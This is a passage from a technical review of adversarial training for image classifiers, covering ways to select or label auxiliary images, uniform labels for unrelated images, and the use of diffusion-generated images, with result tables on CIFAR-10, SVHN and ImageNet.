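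- **Lowest confidence.** Rank the images by the classifier's confidence in its answer and take those at the bottom.
- **Clustering with k-means.** Describe each image by the list of numbers that the network computes just before its class scores. Group these points around k centers, choosing the centers so that the squared distances from points to their centers are as small as possible. Then measure the distances d₁ and d₂ from each image to its nearest and second-nearest centers, and take the images for which Δd = d₂ − d₁ is smallest.
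- **Clustering with Gaussian mixtures.** Fit several normal distributions to the same points, compute the probability that each image belongs to each of them, and take the images whose two highest probabilities are closest.

All three methods fill only part of the new pool with uncertain images and draw the rest at random from the remaining images. Ghosh and colleagues found that using only boundary images led to overfitting. The best share of boundary images was 40% in one CIFAR-10 experiment that used a fifth of a generated pool, and 60% in an SVHN experiment that used a tenth of the extra images.

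For their main test with photographs, they kept 1%, 10% or 20% of the 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues had selected. The table shows the results for 20%, or 100,000 images.

| Auxiliary images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 55.4% | 49.2% | 10.7 hours |
| 100,000 at random | 87.1% | 57.5% | 54.2% | 14.3 hours |
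| 100,000, partly by lowest confidence | 87.0% | 57.9% | 54.5% | 14.7 hours |
| 100,000, partly by Gaussian mixtures | 87.0% | 58.2% | 55.5% | 14.9 hours |
| 100,000, partly by k-means | 88.7% | 60.7% | 57.8% | 14.8 hours |
| All 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% | 58.6% | 28.5 hours |

The k-means pool gave 3.2 points more robust accuracy under PGD than a random pool of the same size, and 3.6 points more under AutoAttack. It came within 1.8 points of the full pool under PGD and 0.8 under AutoAttack. With only 50,000 images, it reached 58.2% under PGD, compared with 56.0% for a random pool. At 100,000 images, the lowest-confidence method was barely better than random selection.

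On SVHN, the k-means method matched the robust accuracy of the full set of 531,000 extra images with only a tenth or a fifth of them. Under PGD, robust accuracy was 86.3% with a tenth and 86.6% with a fifth, compared with 86.0% for the full set and 82.3% for a random fifth. The small lead over the full set disappears under AutoAttack, where robust accuracy was 75.2% with a tenth, 75.1% with a fifth and 75.3% with the full set. Training time fell from 8.4 hours to 3.9.

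Ghosh and colleagues also tried the method on chest X-rays, where labeled images are scarce. They used 852 labeled images from one collection and 5,910 images without labels from another. Robust accuracy was 53% with a random tenth of the auxiliary images, 56% with a tenth chosen by k-means, 57% with a fifth, and 58% with all of them. These differences are too small to interpret because the test set held only about 170 images, which makes the standard error of each score almost 4 points.

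### Less data or less training?

Most of the time saved in these experiments comes from training for fewer epochs. Ghosh and colleagues count every 50,000 images processed as one epoch, so an epoch takes the same time with 100,000 auxiliary images as with 500,000. They trained for 100 epochs with the selected images and 200 with the full pool, because models trained on the full pool reached their best accuracy later.

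A run on the full pool for only 100 epochs gives a more direct comparison. It reached a robust accuracy of 60.6% under PGD and 57.6% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the k-means subset after 100 epochs (60.7% and 57.8%). Selecting the subset took about half an hour. For these photographs, a practitioner could have halved the training time by training for fewer epochs, without choosing any images. The subset's remaining advantage is that it takes up a fifth of the storage.

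The figures above are for a schedule that cuts the learning rate in steps, at epochs 75 and 90. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly, the full pool reached only 54.0% under PGD after 100 epochs. Stopping a 200-epoch run early therefore does much worse than planning for 100 epochs from the start.

Selecting a subset of generated images sped up training. After 100 epochs, a selected fifth of 1 million generated images gave 60.2% accuracy under PGD, while the full set gave 58.5%. But the full set eventually overtook the subset, reaching 61.8% after 400 epochs.

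The comparison with the fully trained pool has another weakness. The table's standard and PGD accuracies for the networks with no auxiliary images and with all 500,000 are identical to those Carmon and colleagues had published for TRADES and for their own network. Ghosh and colleagues may have reused these figures, in which case the 1.8-point gap to the k-means subset would partly reflect differences in training. The 100-epoch comparison does not have this problem.

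### Confident images or uncertain ones?

The 2019 pipelines kept the images with the highest confidence, while the newer method selects images with low certainty. These criteria are compatible because they apply at different stages. Ghosh and colleagues chose their uncertain images from a pool that Carmon and colleagues had already filtered for confidence, so images near the boundary were uncertain only compared with others that the selector had ranked highly. In the full collection of 80 million pictures, the least certain images would mostly be unrelated to the target classes, such as teapots and landscapes.

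Confidence mixes two properties of an image. For the selector with eleven classes, the score for a class such as "cat" can be split into

$$p(\text{cat}) = p(\text{one of the ten classes}) \times p(\text{cat, given one of the ten}).$$

A blurred animal that is either a cat or a dog has a high first factor and a middling second one, while a teapot has a low first factor. Ranking by p(cat) pushes both images down the list, although the blurred animal may be especially useful for robust training. A selector could instead filter by the first factor and then prefer images with a middling second factor. The eleven-class network already provides both numbers, but none of these studies tried this.

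The k-means criterion may still favor mismatched images. Suppose the two nearest centers lie a distance D apart, and an image lies at a distance s from the plane halfway between them. Then

$$\Delta d = d_2 - d_1 = \frac{2Ds}{d_1+d_2}.$$

An image far from both centers has a large denominator, so its Δd is small even if it is no closer to the halfway plane. For example, if the centers are 10 apart, an image on the line between them that is 4 from one and 6 from the other has a Δd of 2. A second image that is equally close to the plane but 20 units from the line is about 20.4 and 20.9 from the centers, so its Δd is about 0.5. By this measure, the second image looks four times closer to the boundary, although it resembles neither class.

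How often this happens depends on how the images are spread out, and Ghosh and colleagues did not report what share of their selected images showed a target class. They warn that the lowest-confidence method can pick noisy outliers, which may explain why it did little better than random selection. The gains from k-means suggest that most of its picks were useful. Carmon and colleagues' experiments with mixing random images into their pool suggest that mostly irrelevant picks would have done worse than a random pool.

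Choosing uncertain images could even reduce the mismatch. The extra SVHN images are easier than the core ones, and a pool ranked by confidence is probably easier than CIFAR-10. The harder images in such a pool would be closer in difficulty to the test set. This might partly explain why a tenth of the extra SVHN images did as well as all of them, but Ghosh and colleagues did not test it.

### When hard images do harm

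Work on the labeled training set suggests the opposite. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) scored each training image by its "learning stability", the share of epochs in which the network classified it correctly under attack, and treated images with low stability as low-quality. The rankings were similar across networks and training methods. Many of the lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 images look ambiguous, and people also struggle to identify them after a small perturbation.

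With a small network and plain adversarial training, Dong and colleagues could discard the lowest-ranked images, up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet (a third collection of small photographs), and lose less than 1 point of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Removing the same number at random lowered robust accuracy quickly. Discarding fewer of the lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 images even raised it slightly. In ordinary training, by contrast, the less stable half of CIFAR-10 gave higher standard accuracy than the more stable half.

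Dong and colleagues suspect that these images lie close to the decision boundary, so that the permitted changes to images of different classes overlap. No classifier can classify every image in such an overlap correctly. If so, Ghosh and colleagues seek out images similar to the ones Dong and colleagues discard.

Different starting images may explain part of the conflict. CIFAR-10 includes ambiguous pictures that people labeled by hand, while the auxiliary pool contains only pictures that a selector could classify easily. The hardest images in an easy pool may be only moderately hard for a robust network. Ghosh and colleagues also mixed in random images, which limits the damage from any selected images that are too hard to be useful. Scoring the same auxiliary images by both measures would show how much the two groups disagree, but neither study did so.

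### Scoring images without training on them

Choosing auxiliary images by learning stability takes a lot of computation, since it requires adversarial training on the images that a practitioner hopes to leave out. In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) computed stability scores for only 100,000 generated images and the original CIFAR-10 images. The score measures how much the network's probability for the correct class fluctuates during training, using the standard deviation over ten epochs at a time. They then gave each of 2 million further generated images the average score of its nearest neighbors in a network's feature space, and kept the half with the higher scores.

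The table compares this with random removal at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack. The scores for CIFAR-10 itself came from a full training run, without extrapolation.

| Training set | Share removed | Robust accuracy, random removal | Robust accuracy, removal by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 47.58% | 52.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 44.93% | 41.04% |
| CIFAR-10 and 2 million generated images | 50% of the generated images | 63.13% | 62.29% |
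| The same, with equal numbers per class | 50% of the generated images | not reported | 63.56% |

Training on all of CIFAR-10 gave 54.19%. Choosing which images to remove by score helped when Nieth and colleagues removed a quarter of them, but did worse than removing images at random when they removed half. This may be because steadily learned images have low scores, so heavy pruning removes many easy images that robust training still needs. Dong and colleagues kept those images and lost much less accuracy, though with a different network.

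For the generated images, the best version of the method beat random removal by only 0.4 points, while enforcing equal numbers per class changed the result by 1.3 points. Both 2019 pipelines also required equal numbers per class, and they filled their frog and deer quotas with poor matches or repeated images. Neither group tested whether fewer but better frog images would have worked as well.

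## Can images that show none of the target classes help?

The selection methods above try to keep images of the target classes and discard the rest. Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained on unrelated images instead. Their network learns to give each of these images the same probability for every class, even under attack. On CIFAR-10 this added just under 2 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while Gowal and colleagues gained about 7.5 points from relevant web images. Pseudo-labeling unrelated images can push robust accuracy below the labeled-only baseline. But when the images resemble the target classes, pseudo-labels work much better than uniform labels.

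### A label that favors no class

Instead of a pseudo-label, Lee and colleagues give each unrelated image a uniform label, t = (1/c, …, 1/c), where c is the number of classes. They call the method out-of-distribution data augmented training, or OAT. Its adversarial version minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\tilde x+\delta,t)\Big].$$

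The first part is ordinary adversarial training on labeled images. In the second part, the attacker perturbs an unrelated image x̃ to make the network favor some class, and the network is trained to give every class equal probability. Such uniform predictions were a failure in Uesato and colleagues' experiment with online targets, where the images showed the target classes. Each batch is half labeled images and half unrelated ones, and λ is 1 in the main experiments.

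### Fragile features that many images share

Lee and colleagues explain the method with a model that has two kinds of feature. A robust feature, such as the shape of a wheel, is a reliable sign of the class. A non-robust feature is a faint pattern that also correlates with the class but is easy for an attacker to exploit. They assume that unrelated images contain the same non-robust features as the target images but none of the robust ones. They support this by citing Naseer and colleagues, who trained a perturbation generator on paintings, cartoons or medical images and found that it could fool ImageNet classifiers.

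In the model, a target image with label y = ±1 has one robust feature that averages y and d non-robust features that each average ηy. In an unrelated image, the robust feature averages 0 and the non-robust ones average ηq, where q = ±1 is a hidden sign with no connection to the real classes. The classifier converts a sum of the features, weighted by w, into a probability p for the class +1. It starts with weight 1/d on every non-robust feature and 0 on the robust one, so it is accurate but easy to attack.

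With two classes, the uniform label asks for p = ½, which is a score of zero. The attacker therefore pushes the score away from zero, in the direction it already leans, and moves each non-robust feature from an average of ηq to (η + s)q, where s is the size of the shift. The gradient of the loss for the weight on feature z is the average of (p − ½)z. Under a successful attack, p is close to 1 when q = +1 and close to 0 when q = −1, so p − ½ is about q/2 and the gradient is about

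$$\tfrac{q}{2}\cdot(\eta+s)\,q=\tfrac12(\eta+s).$$

This is positive for either value of q, so each training step lowers the weights on the non-robust features. The gradient for the robust feature is zero at this point, because the attacker gains nothing by changing a feature with zero weight.

Once the robust feature has a positive weight, the attacker shifts it too, and its gradient becomes s/2. If η = 2 and s = 1, the gradients are 1.5 for a non-robust feature and 0.5 for the robust one. Training on unrelated images alone would eventually shrink every weight to zero, and the network would give every class the same probability. The labeled target images must rebuild the weight on the robust feature, so the balance set by λ matters.

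The calculation does not depend on non-robust features being easier to attack, since the attacker can shift every feature by the same s. It shows only that uniform labels reduce weights fastest on features that the unrelated images contain. If those images also contained the robust feature, with an average of q, its gradient would be ½(1 + s), or 1.0 in the example instead of 0.5. Training on a deer photograph with a uniform label would therefore make the network rely less on antlers.

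### Large gains under PGD, smaller ones under AutoAttack

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues drew unrelated images from 80 Million Tiny Images. They trained a selector with an extra "none of these" class, as Carmon and colleagues had done, but kept the 1 million images it most confidently put in that class. They also used ten ImageNet classes as a target, at 64 by 64 pixels, and drew unrelated images from the other 990 classes. They trained a Wide ResNet 34-10 for the CIFAR datasets and a smaller ResNet-18 for ImageNet. Each baseline trained for the same number of steps with the same batch size.

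| Target and training method | Gain under 100-step PGD | AutoAttack, labeled images only | AutoAttack, with unrelated images | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 6.9 points | 48.29% | 49.98% | 1.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 4.0 points | 52.83% | 54.63% | 1.8 points |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 5.4 points | 22.76% | 25.36% | 2.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 4.0 points | 26.91% | 27.83% | 0.9 points |
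| Ten ImageNet classes, adversarial training | 10.3 points | 48.34% | 53.83% | 5.5 points |

The gain under AutoAttack is a quarter to half of the gain under PGD. But for relevant web images, Gowal and colleagues measured nearly the same gain under weak and strong attacks. The gains under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 are small but exceed the quarter of a point by which repeated training runs typically vary.

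Lee and colleagues suggest that stronger attacks, such as Carlini–Wagner, target features that are rarer in unrelated images. When they raised λ from 1 to 5, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 57.45% to 59.48%, while accuracy under Carlini–Wagner fell from 52.65% to 51.24%. Someone choosing between these two values using PGD alone would pick 5, which gives lower accuracy under Carlini–Wagner.

Even images very different from the target data can help. Using house numbers, Simpsons cartoons or photographs of fashion products as the unrelated images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2.9 to 3.5 points under PGD attacks, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 points under Carlini–Wagner attacks. The gain on ImageNet may have been larger because the target set had only 9,894 training images.

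A harder ImageNet test used ten dog breeds as the target classes. Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 14.8% to about 17%, whether the unrelated images came from the rest of ImageNet or from Places365, a set of scene photographs. But standard accuracy fell from 53.6% to 48.2% with the ImageNet images and to 50.5% with the scenes. ImageNet contains many other dog breeds, so training on some of its images may have led the network to ignore features it needed.

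### Attacking the labeled images, the unrelated ones, or both

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, had already used practically the same loss for another purpose. They wanted a classifier that reports low confidence on unfamiliar images, even when an attacker tries to raise it. Their method, RATIO, allows a different attack size for each kind of image, and they used ℓ2 attacks of size 0.25 or 0.5 on labeled CIFAR-10 images and of size 1 on random tiny images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

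| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| Uniform labels on unrelated images, no attacks | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Attacks on unrelated images only | 94.1% | 52.3% |
| Attacks of size 0.25 on labeled images only | 94.0% | 65.0% |
| Attacks on both, size 0.25 on labeled images | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| Attacks of size 0.5 on labeled images only | 90.8% | 70.4% |
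| Attacks on both, size 0.5 on labeled images | 91.1% | 73.3% |

Uniform labels gave no robustness without attacks during training. When only the unrelated images were attacked during training, the network resisted more than half of the attacks on CIFAR-10 test images, so stability learned around unrelated photographs does carry over to CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues saw a negligible gain from pseudo-labeled random photographs, but their baseline was already trained on perturbed labeled images and so had much of this stability without them.

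Adding unrelated images also improved the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. Training on labeled and unrelated images with attacks of size 0.25 matched the robust accuracy of training on labeled images alone with attacks of size 0.5, and standard accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Augustin and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the larger effective training set, since the network learns constant behavior around both kinds of image. With the unrelated images, robust accuracy peaked at the end of training rather than earlier, as it did with labeled images alone.

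On SVHN, the gain was only 0.3 points for attacks of size 0.5 and 1.8 points for size 0.25. Augustin and colleagues think the gain was small because the tiny images look so unlike house numbers that the two are easy to tell apart. If so, unrelated images work best when they have something in common with the target images.

Later work with this loss has mostly kept to its original purpose, detecting unrelated images. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) note in *HALO* that the method ALOE optimizes the same objective for ℓ∞ attacks. They adapt TRADES to detection, with attacks that disguise unrelated images as target images and vice versa. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unrelated image as more foreign than a random target image. HALO's AUROC was higher than the next best method's by an average of 3.15 points without attacks and 7.07 points with them. Karunanayake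 and colleagues treat such detection as a separate problem from classifying perturbed target images correctly, so these gains are not evidence about robust accuracy.

### Do uniform labels blur the classes?

Park, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Agnostic Undesirable Feature Deactivation Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, object that the theory behind uniform labels assumes robust and non-robust features are already separate before the network's last layer, whereas a real network learns its features during training. A uniform label on an unrelated image requires equal scores for all classes, which places the image's features on the decision boundary. Park and colleagues argue that this also pulls the features of target images toward the boundary. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between the features of images from different classes was 0.116 without unrelated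 images and 0.286 when training included unrelated images with uniform labels.

Greater similarity between two classes' features need not cause more errors. The derivation in the supplement to *Task-Agnostic Undesirable Feature Deactivation Using Out-of-Distribution Data* adds to each class's features a component that lies on the boundary between the two classes. This component makes the features point in more similar directions but does not change which class scores higher. In the paper's tests, uniform labels raised standard accuracy from 94.2% to between 94.4% and 94.6%.

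Their alternative trains the network to produce features close to zero for unrelated images. It reached 94.5% with house numbers and 95.0% with scene photographs. Under a 100-step PGD attack, adversarial training alone scored 44.26%, while their method scored 44.37% with house numbers and 45.48% with scene photographs. They did not test uniform labels under attack, so their results do not show which treatment makes a classifier more robust.

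### When pseudo-labels win

*Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (Lee and Lee, 2022) compared three ways of labeling the same auxiliary datasets when training on CIFAR-10: uniform labels; the datasets' own labels, such as "bedroom", which the network learned through a separate output layer; and CIFAR-10 pseudo-labels, as in robust self-training. The first two used a Wide ResNet 28-10 with adversarial training, which scored 48.53% under AutoAttack when trained on labeled images alone. Pseudo-labeling used a Wide ResNet 34-10 with TRADES, for which the same baseline was 53.93%. The table shows each method's change from its own baseline, in percentage points.

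| Auxiliary images | Uniform labels | Own labels, separate output | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.00 | −1.09 | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.36 | −0.05 | −3.12 |
| Places365 | +0.71 | +0.35 | −1.12 |
| ImageNet | +1.28 | +1.80 | −0.14 |

Pseudo-labels did the most harm with CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. Lee and Lee call this negative transfer, the same kind of harm as in the earlier example of wet leaves labeled "frog". A uniform label avoids it because it favors no class. CIFAR-100 also has only 50,000 training images, so the network sees each wrong label many times and may memorize it. This could explain why Carmon and colleagues, who used ten times as many random photographs, found no such loss.

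The ranking reversed when Lee and Lee kept only the 100,000 ImageNet pictures closest to CIFAR-10. Pseudo-labeling them raised robust accuracy to 56.56%, 2.6 points above the baseline, while giving the same pictures uniform labels resulted in 51.54%, apparently 2.4 points below it. This matches the calculation for the deer photograph, in which a uniform label removes weight from the features that identify a class. Pseudo-labeling the closest 500,000 pictures gave 55.63%, so adding less similar images reduced the gain.

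### Using both treatments at once

Most pools contain both relevant and unrelated images, so Lee and Lee's method decides how to treat each image during training. After five passes through the labeled data, it sets a confidence threshold at roughly half the network's average confidence on target images. Images below the threshold get uniform labels, and images above it are trained on their own labels through the separate output layer. With all of ImageNet as the pool, this reached 56.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as pseudo-labeling the closest 100,000 images. The method needs no advance filtering of the pool, but it requires labels for the auxiliary images and took 103 hours to train, compared with 52 for the TRADES baseline.

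More data did not always help. With plain adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.78% with ImageNet alone, 49.48% with Places365 alone, and 49.58% with both. Lee and Lee suspect that when batches are small, the less useful images dilute each training step.

Lee and colleagues had already combined the two treatments for unlabeled pools. They replaced half of the pseudo-labeled images in each batch with unrelated images given uniform labels, and robust accuracy rose even when the pseudo-labeled set was large. However, they measured robust accuracy with 100-step PGD, the attack under which unrelated images appear to help most.

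They also added unrelated images to the training method of Carmon and colleagues, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose there too. They attribute the gain to the uniform labels, which may keep the network from memorizing wrong pseudo-labels. But they also gave pseudo-labeled images twice the total weight of labeled ones, whereas Carmon and colleagues had weighted the two groups equally. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.95 points from a similar change without any unrelated images, so the new weighting may account for part of the improvement.

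## Are generated images a milder case of the same mismatch?

Since 2021, researchers have largely replaced web photographs with generated images in robust training. Most of the photographs had come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew in 2020, and image generators were by then good enough to take its place. A generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set imitates the target distribution closely but not exactly, and the gain in robust accuracy depends on how close it comes. Compared with half a million web photographs, a million images from a 2020 generator helped somewhat less, and a million from a 2022 generator helped about as much.

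### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

The makers of Tiny Images took more than 53,000 nouns directly from WordNet as search keywords, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*. In 2020 Abeba Birhane, a PhD student at the Irish software research center Lero, found racist and misogynistic slurs among the labels, according to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020). VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 images were labeled with the same racial slur and that the collection also included pornographic pictures taken without consent.

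Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman, who created the collection, took it offline permanently and asked researchers to delete their copies. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they blamed the automated use of WordNet nouns. They also said that people can hardly recognize what such small pictures show, so checking all 80 million by hand would not guarantee that the problem was fixed.

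The 500,000 pictures that Carmon and colleagues had selected stayed in use, and Ghosh and colleagues still trained on them for their 2026 paper. But *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) presented its method partly as a way to avoid the withdrawn collection. Using a generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images also removes the problem of copied test images.

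### What a generator can add

Their method is robust self-training using images from a generator instead of the web. Their best generator was DDPM, a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and produces a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

The generator learns from the same 50,000 labeled images as the classifier, so it adds no outside information about the target distribution. Gowal and colleagues proposed that its images help because they are varied and do not duplicate the training set. They tested this with a very crude generator, a single normal distribution fitted to the pixel values of each class, which produces colored blurs. Mixing a million of these samples into training raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when 80% of each batch was real images. This gain is a little more than twice the standard deviation between repeated runs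 (0.39 points), but it comes from the best of several mixtures, so the true gain may be smaller.

The table compares this generator with four better ones, each supplying a million images to a Wide ResNet 28-10. FID (Fréchet inception distance), a common measure of image quality, is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions, one fitted to a network's features of the generated images and the other to its features of real images. Lower is better. For the third column, the researchers pooled 10,000 images from each of the generator, the training set and the test set, and found every generated image's nearest neighbor in the pool. If the generator matched the target perfectly, about a third of these neighbors would be other generated images.

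| Generator | FID | Generated images whose nearest neighbor is also generated | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.4% |
| One normal distribution per class | 117.6 | 99.7% | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 75.9% | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 41.5% | 60.7% |

DDPM added 6.3 points and StyleGAN2 only 3.7, although StyleGAN2 has the better FID. The neighbor shares rank the two correctly but differ only slightly.

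The effect of the mismatch is clearer when the network trains on generated images alone. A network trained on DDPM images had 58.4% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, 5.7 points lower than on new DDPM images. A network trained on BigGAN images had about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN images but 43.3% on CIFAR-10, a drop of 51.6 points. Gowal and colleagues suspect that BigGAN's images are easy to classify robustly because they vary too little.

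### Larger networks cope better with poor images

To control the mismatch completely, the same researchers treated BigGAN as the target distribution and tested networks on new BigGAN images. In one experiment, 99% of the generated training images were colored blurs, and the remaining 1% were BigGAN images from zero to ten of the classes. Robust accuracy rose as more classes appeared in that 1%, but a small ResNet-18 gained much less than a Wide ResNet 70-16 and finished 17.4 points lower. Network size mattered much less when the training images came mostly from the target.

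Their explanation is that a large network can fit both the blurs and the real targets, while a small one has to fit the real targets less well in order to fit the blurs. This is consistent with the earlier experiment in which random photographs hurt the stability training of a small network, although the test images in that experiment were real.

The same dependence appeared on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Adding 5 million DDPM images raised robust accuracy from 44.4% to 45.3% for a ResNet-152, but only from 42.6% to 42.8% for the smaller ResNet-50. Both gains are far smaller than those on CIFAR-10. ImageNet already has over a million labeled images, so generated images may add less.

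### ARC: telling real from generated images under attack

Because tiny artifacts give generated images away, an ordinary real-or-fake classifier is almost perfect against every generator and cannot rank them. Sehwag and colleagues therefore train the real-or-fake classifier, or discriminator, against an attacker who may perturb every image by up to ε. If the two distributions are close, a small perturbation makes their images indistinguishable, and the discriminator falls to 50%, the accuracy of guessing. If they are far apart, this takes a large perturbation. ARC is the area between the discriminator's accuracy curve and the 50% line:

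$$\text{ARC}=\int_0^\infty\Big(\text{accuracy of the best discriminator under attacks of size }\epsilon-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\epsilon .$$

If every generated image in the earlier brightness example is 10 steps brighter than its real counterpart, the discriminator is always right until ε reaches 5 steps, when the attacker can move both images to the midpoint. ARC is then 5 × ½ = 2.5 steps. If the generated images are only 1 step brighter, ARC is 0.25 steps, although an ordinary discriminator is perfect in both cases.

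The Wasserstein distance W in this example is 10 steps, four times ARC, and in general it is at least four times ARC. Computing W pairs each real image with a generated one. If two paired images are within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move both to the same point, and the discriminator must be wrong about one of them. Its accuracy can therefore exceed ½ by at most half the share of pairs that are more than 2ε apart. Integrating this bound over all ε shows that ARC is at most W/4.

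The inequality holds in only one direction, so a small ARC does not prove that the distance is small. ARC also ignores labels. A generator that produced perfect images of frogs whenever it was given the label "deer" would have an ARC of zero, provided it produced frogs and deer equally often.

Sehwag and colleagues tested ARC on a diffusion model and six generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to fool a discriminator. For each generator, they trained a ResNet-18 on a million generated images and no real ones, then measured its robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set.

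| Training images | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real | 48.7% | – | – |
| DDPM | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

ARC ranked all seven generative models in the order of the robustness they gave. FID ranked StyleGAN above DDPM, and it ranked DiffCrBigGAN well above WGAN-ALP, even though WGAN-ALP gave about 10 points more robust accuracy than DiffCrBigGAN. Only DDPM's million images gave more robustness than the 50,000 real ones.

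The perfect ranking is partly luck, since just 0.3 points of robust accuracy separate DiffCrBigGAN from NDA. ARC predicts the order better than the size of the differences. It more than triples between StyleGAN and WGAN-ALP, while robust accuracy falls by 1.5 points. Training one small robust classifier on each pool and testing it on held-out photographs may take no more compute than ARC, which requires a separate adversarial training run for every ε.

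### How much image quality matters

In 2022 a new diffusion model, EDM, produced better images than DDPM in about 20 steps. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM's images with EDM's and kept the training procedure nearly unchanged. They also deliberately lowered image quality by using older sampling methods or fewer steps. Each network in the table is a Wide ResNet 28-10, and each pool holds a million generated images.

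| Generated images | FID | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.6% | 54.4% |
| Earlier diffusion model, old sampling method | 10.06 | 87.0% | 60.5% |
| Earlier diffusion model, improved sampling | 2.98 | 88.1% | 61.5% |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.64 | 89.4% | 61.9% |
| EDM, 20 steps | 1.96 | 89.8% | 62.5% |
| EDM, 20 steps, class chosen in advance | 1.82 | 91.1% | 63.4% |

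Robust accuracy rises as FID falls, but even the worst images in the table give about two thirds of the largest gain. With only five steps, FID rose to about 38, but robust accuracy was still around 57%. Five repeated runs varied by about 0.1 points, so most of these differences are real.

FID predicts the gain better here than in the comparison of GANs because these images all come from diffusion models. The relationship does not hold across types of generator. Diffusion images with an FID of 10 added 6 points, while BigGAN images with an FID of 14 added 1.6.

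The last row also changes the labels. Its images are labeled with the class the generator was told to produce, whereas the other rows use pseudo-labels from a classifier that is 96% accurate. Some of the extra 0.9 points may therefore come from better labels. In the earlier DDPM experiments, using a labeler that was only 74% accurate lowered the score of a network of the same size by about 2.6 points, but the network still scored well above the baseline without generated images.

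A generator's training data can matter more than its quality. On Tiny-ImageNet, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4% with an EDM trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, and to 31.3% with one trained on all of ImageNet, which contains Tiny-ImageNet. The second EDM had learned from many more photographs of the same kinds of object, so its images indirectly brought in outside data.

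The pool that most closely imitates the target distribution may not be the most useful. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model to produce more images near the decision boundary, deliberately moving its output away from the target distribution. They report that this reduced computation while maintaining robustness.

### How many images, and in what mixture

A generator can supply any number of images, but a training run of fixed length benefits from only a limited number. Wang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet 28-10 for 400 epochs of 50,000 images each. Robust accuracy was 58.9% with 100,000 generated images, 62.8% with 500,000, 63.4% with 1 million and 64.5% with 50 million. Robust accuracy usually falls late in training, by about 9 points without generated images, but this decline disappeared with around 500,000 of them.

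Longer training then raised accuracy more than additional images did. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, accuracy rose from 63.7% after 400 epochs to 67.3% after 2,400. Without generated images, doubling the training time lowered accuracy. The best result, 70.7%, came from training a Wide ResNet 70-16 on 50 million generated images for 2,000 epochs. At the reported speed, that run would take about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors, and it uses each generated image less than twice on average.

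Accuracy never fell substantially as the pool grew, whereas large amounts of shifted data did harm in the experiments of De Silva and colleagues. One reason may be that every batch contained a fixed share of real images, however large the pool was. Longer training and larger networks both raised the plateau seen at 400 epochs, so the limits of the network were at least part of its cause. The remaining mismatch may also have contributed.

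The best share of real images in each batch depends on the generator. It was 80% for the crude colored blurs and 30% for a million EDM images. With 5 million EDM images, 20% did better than 30% by at most 0.2 points. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) also found 30% best for certified accuracy, and the 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues found the same share best for web photographs. This suggests that good generated images and well-chosen web images deserve similar weight in training.

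Leaving out the real images lowers accuracy, but a million DDPM images alone still gave 58.4%, about 4 points more than the 50,000 real images alone.

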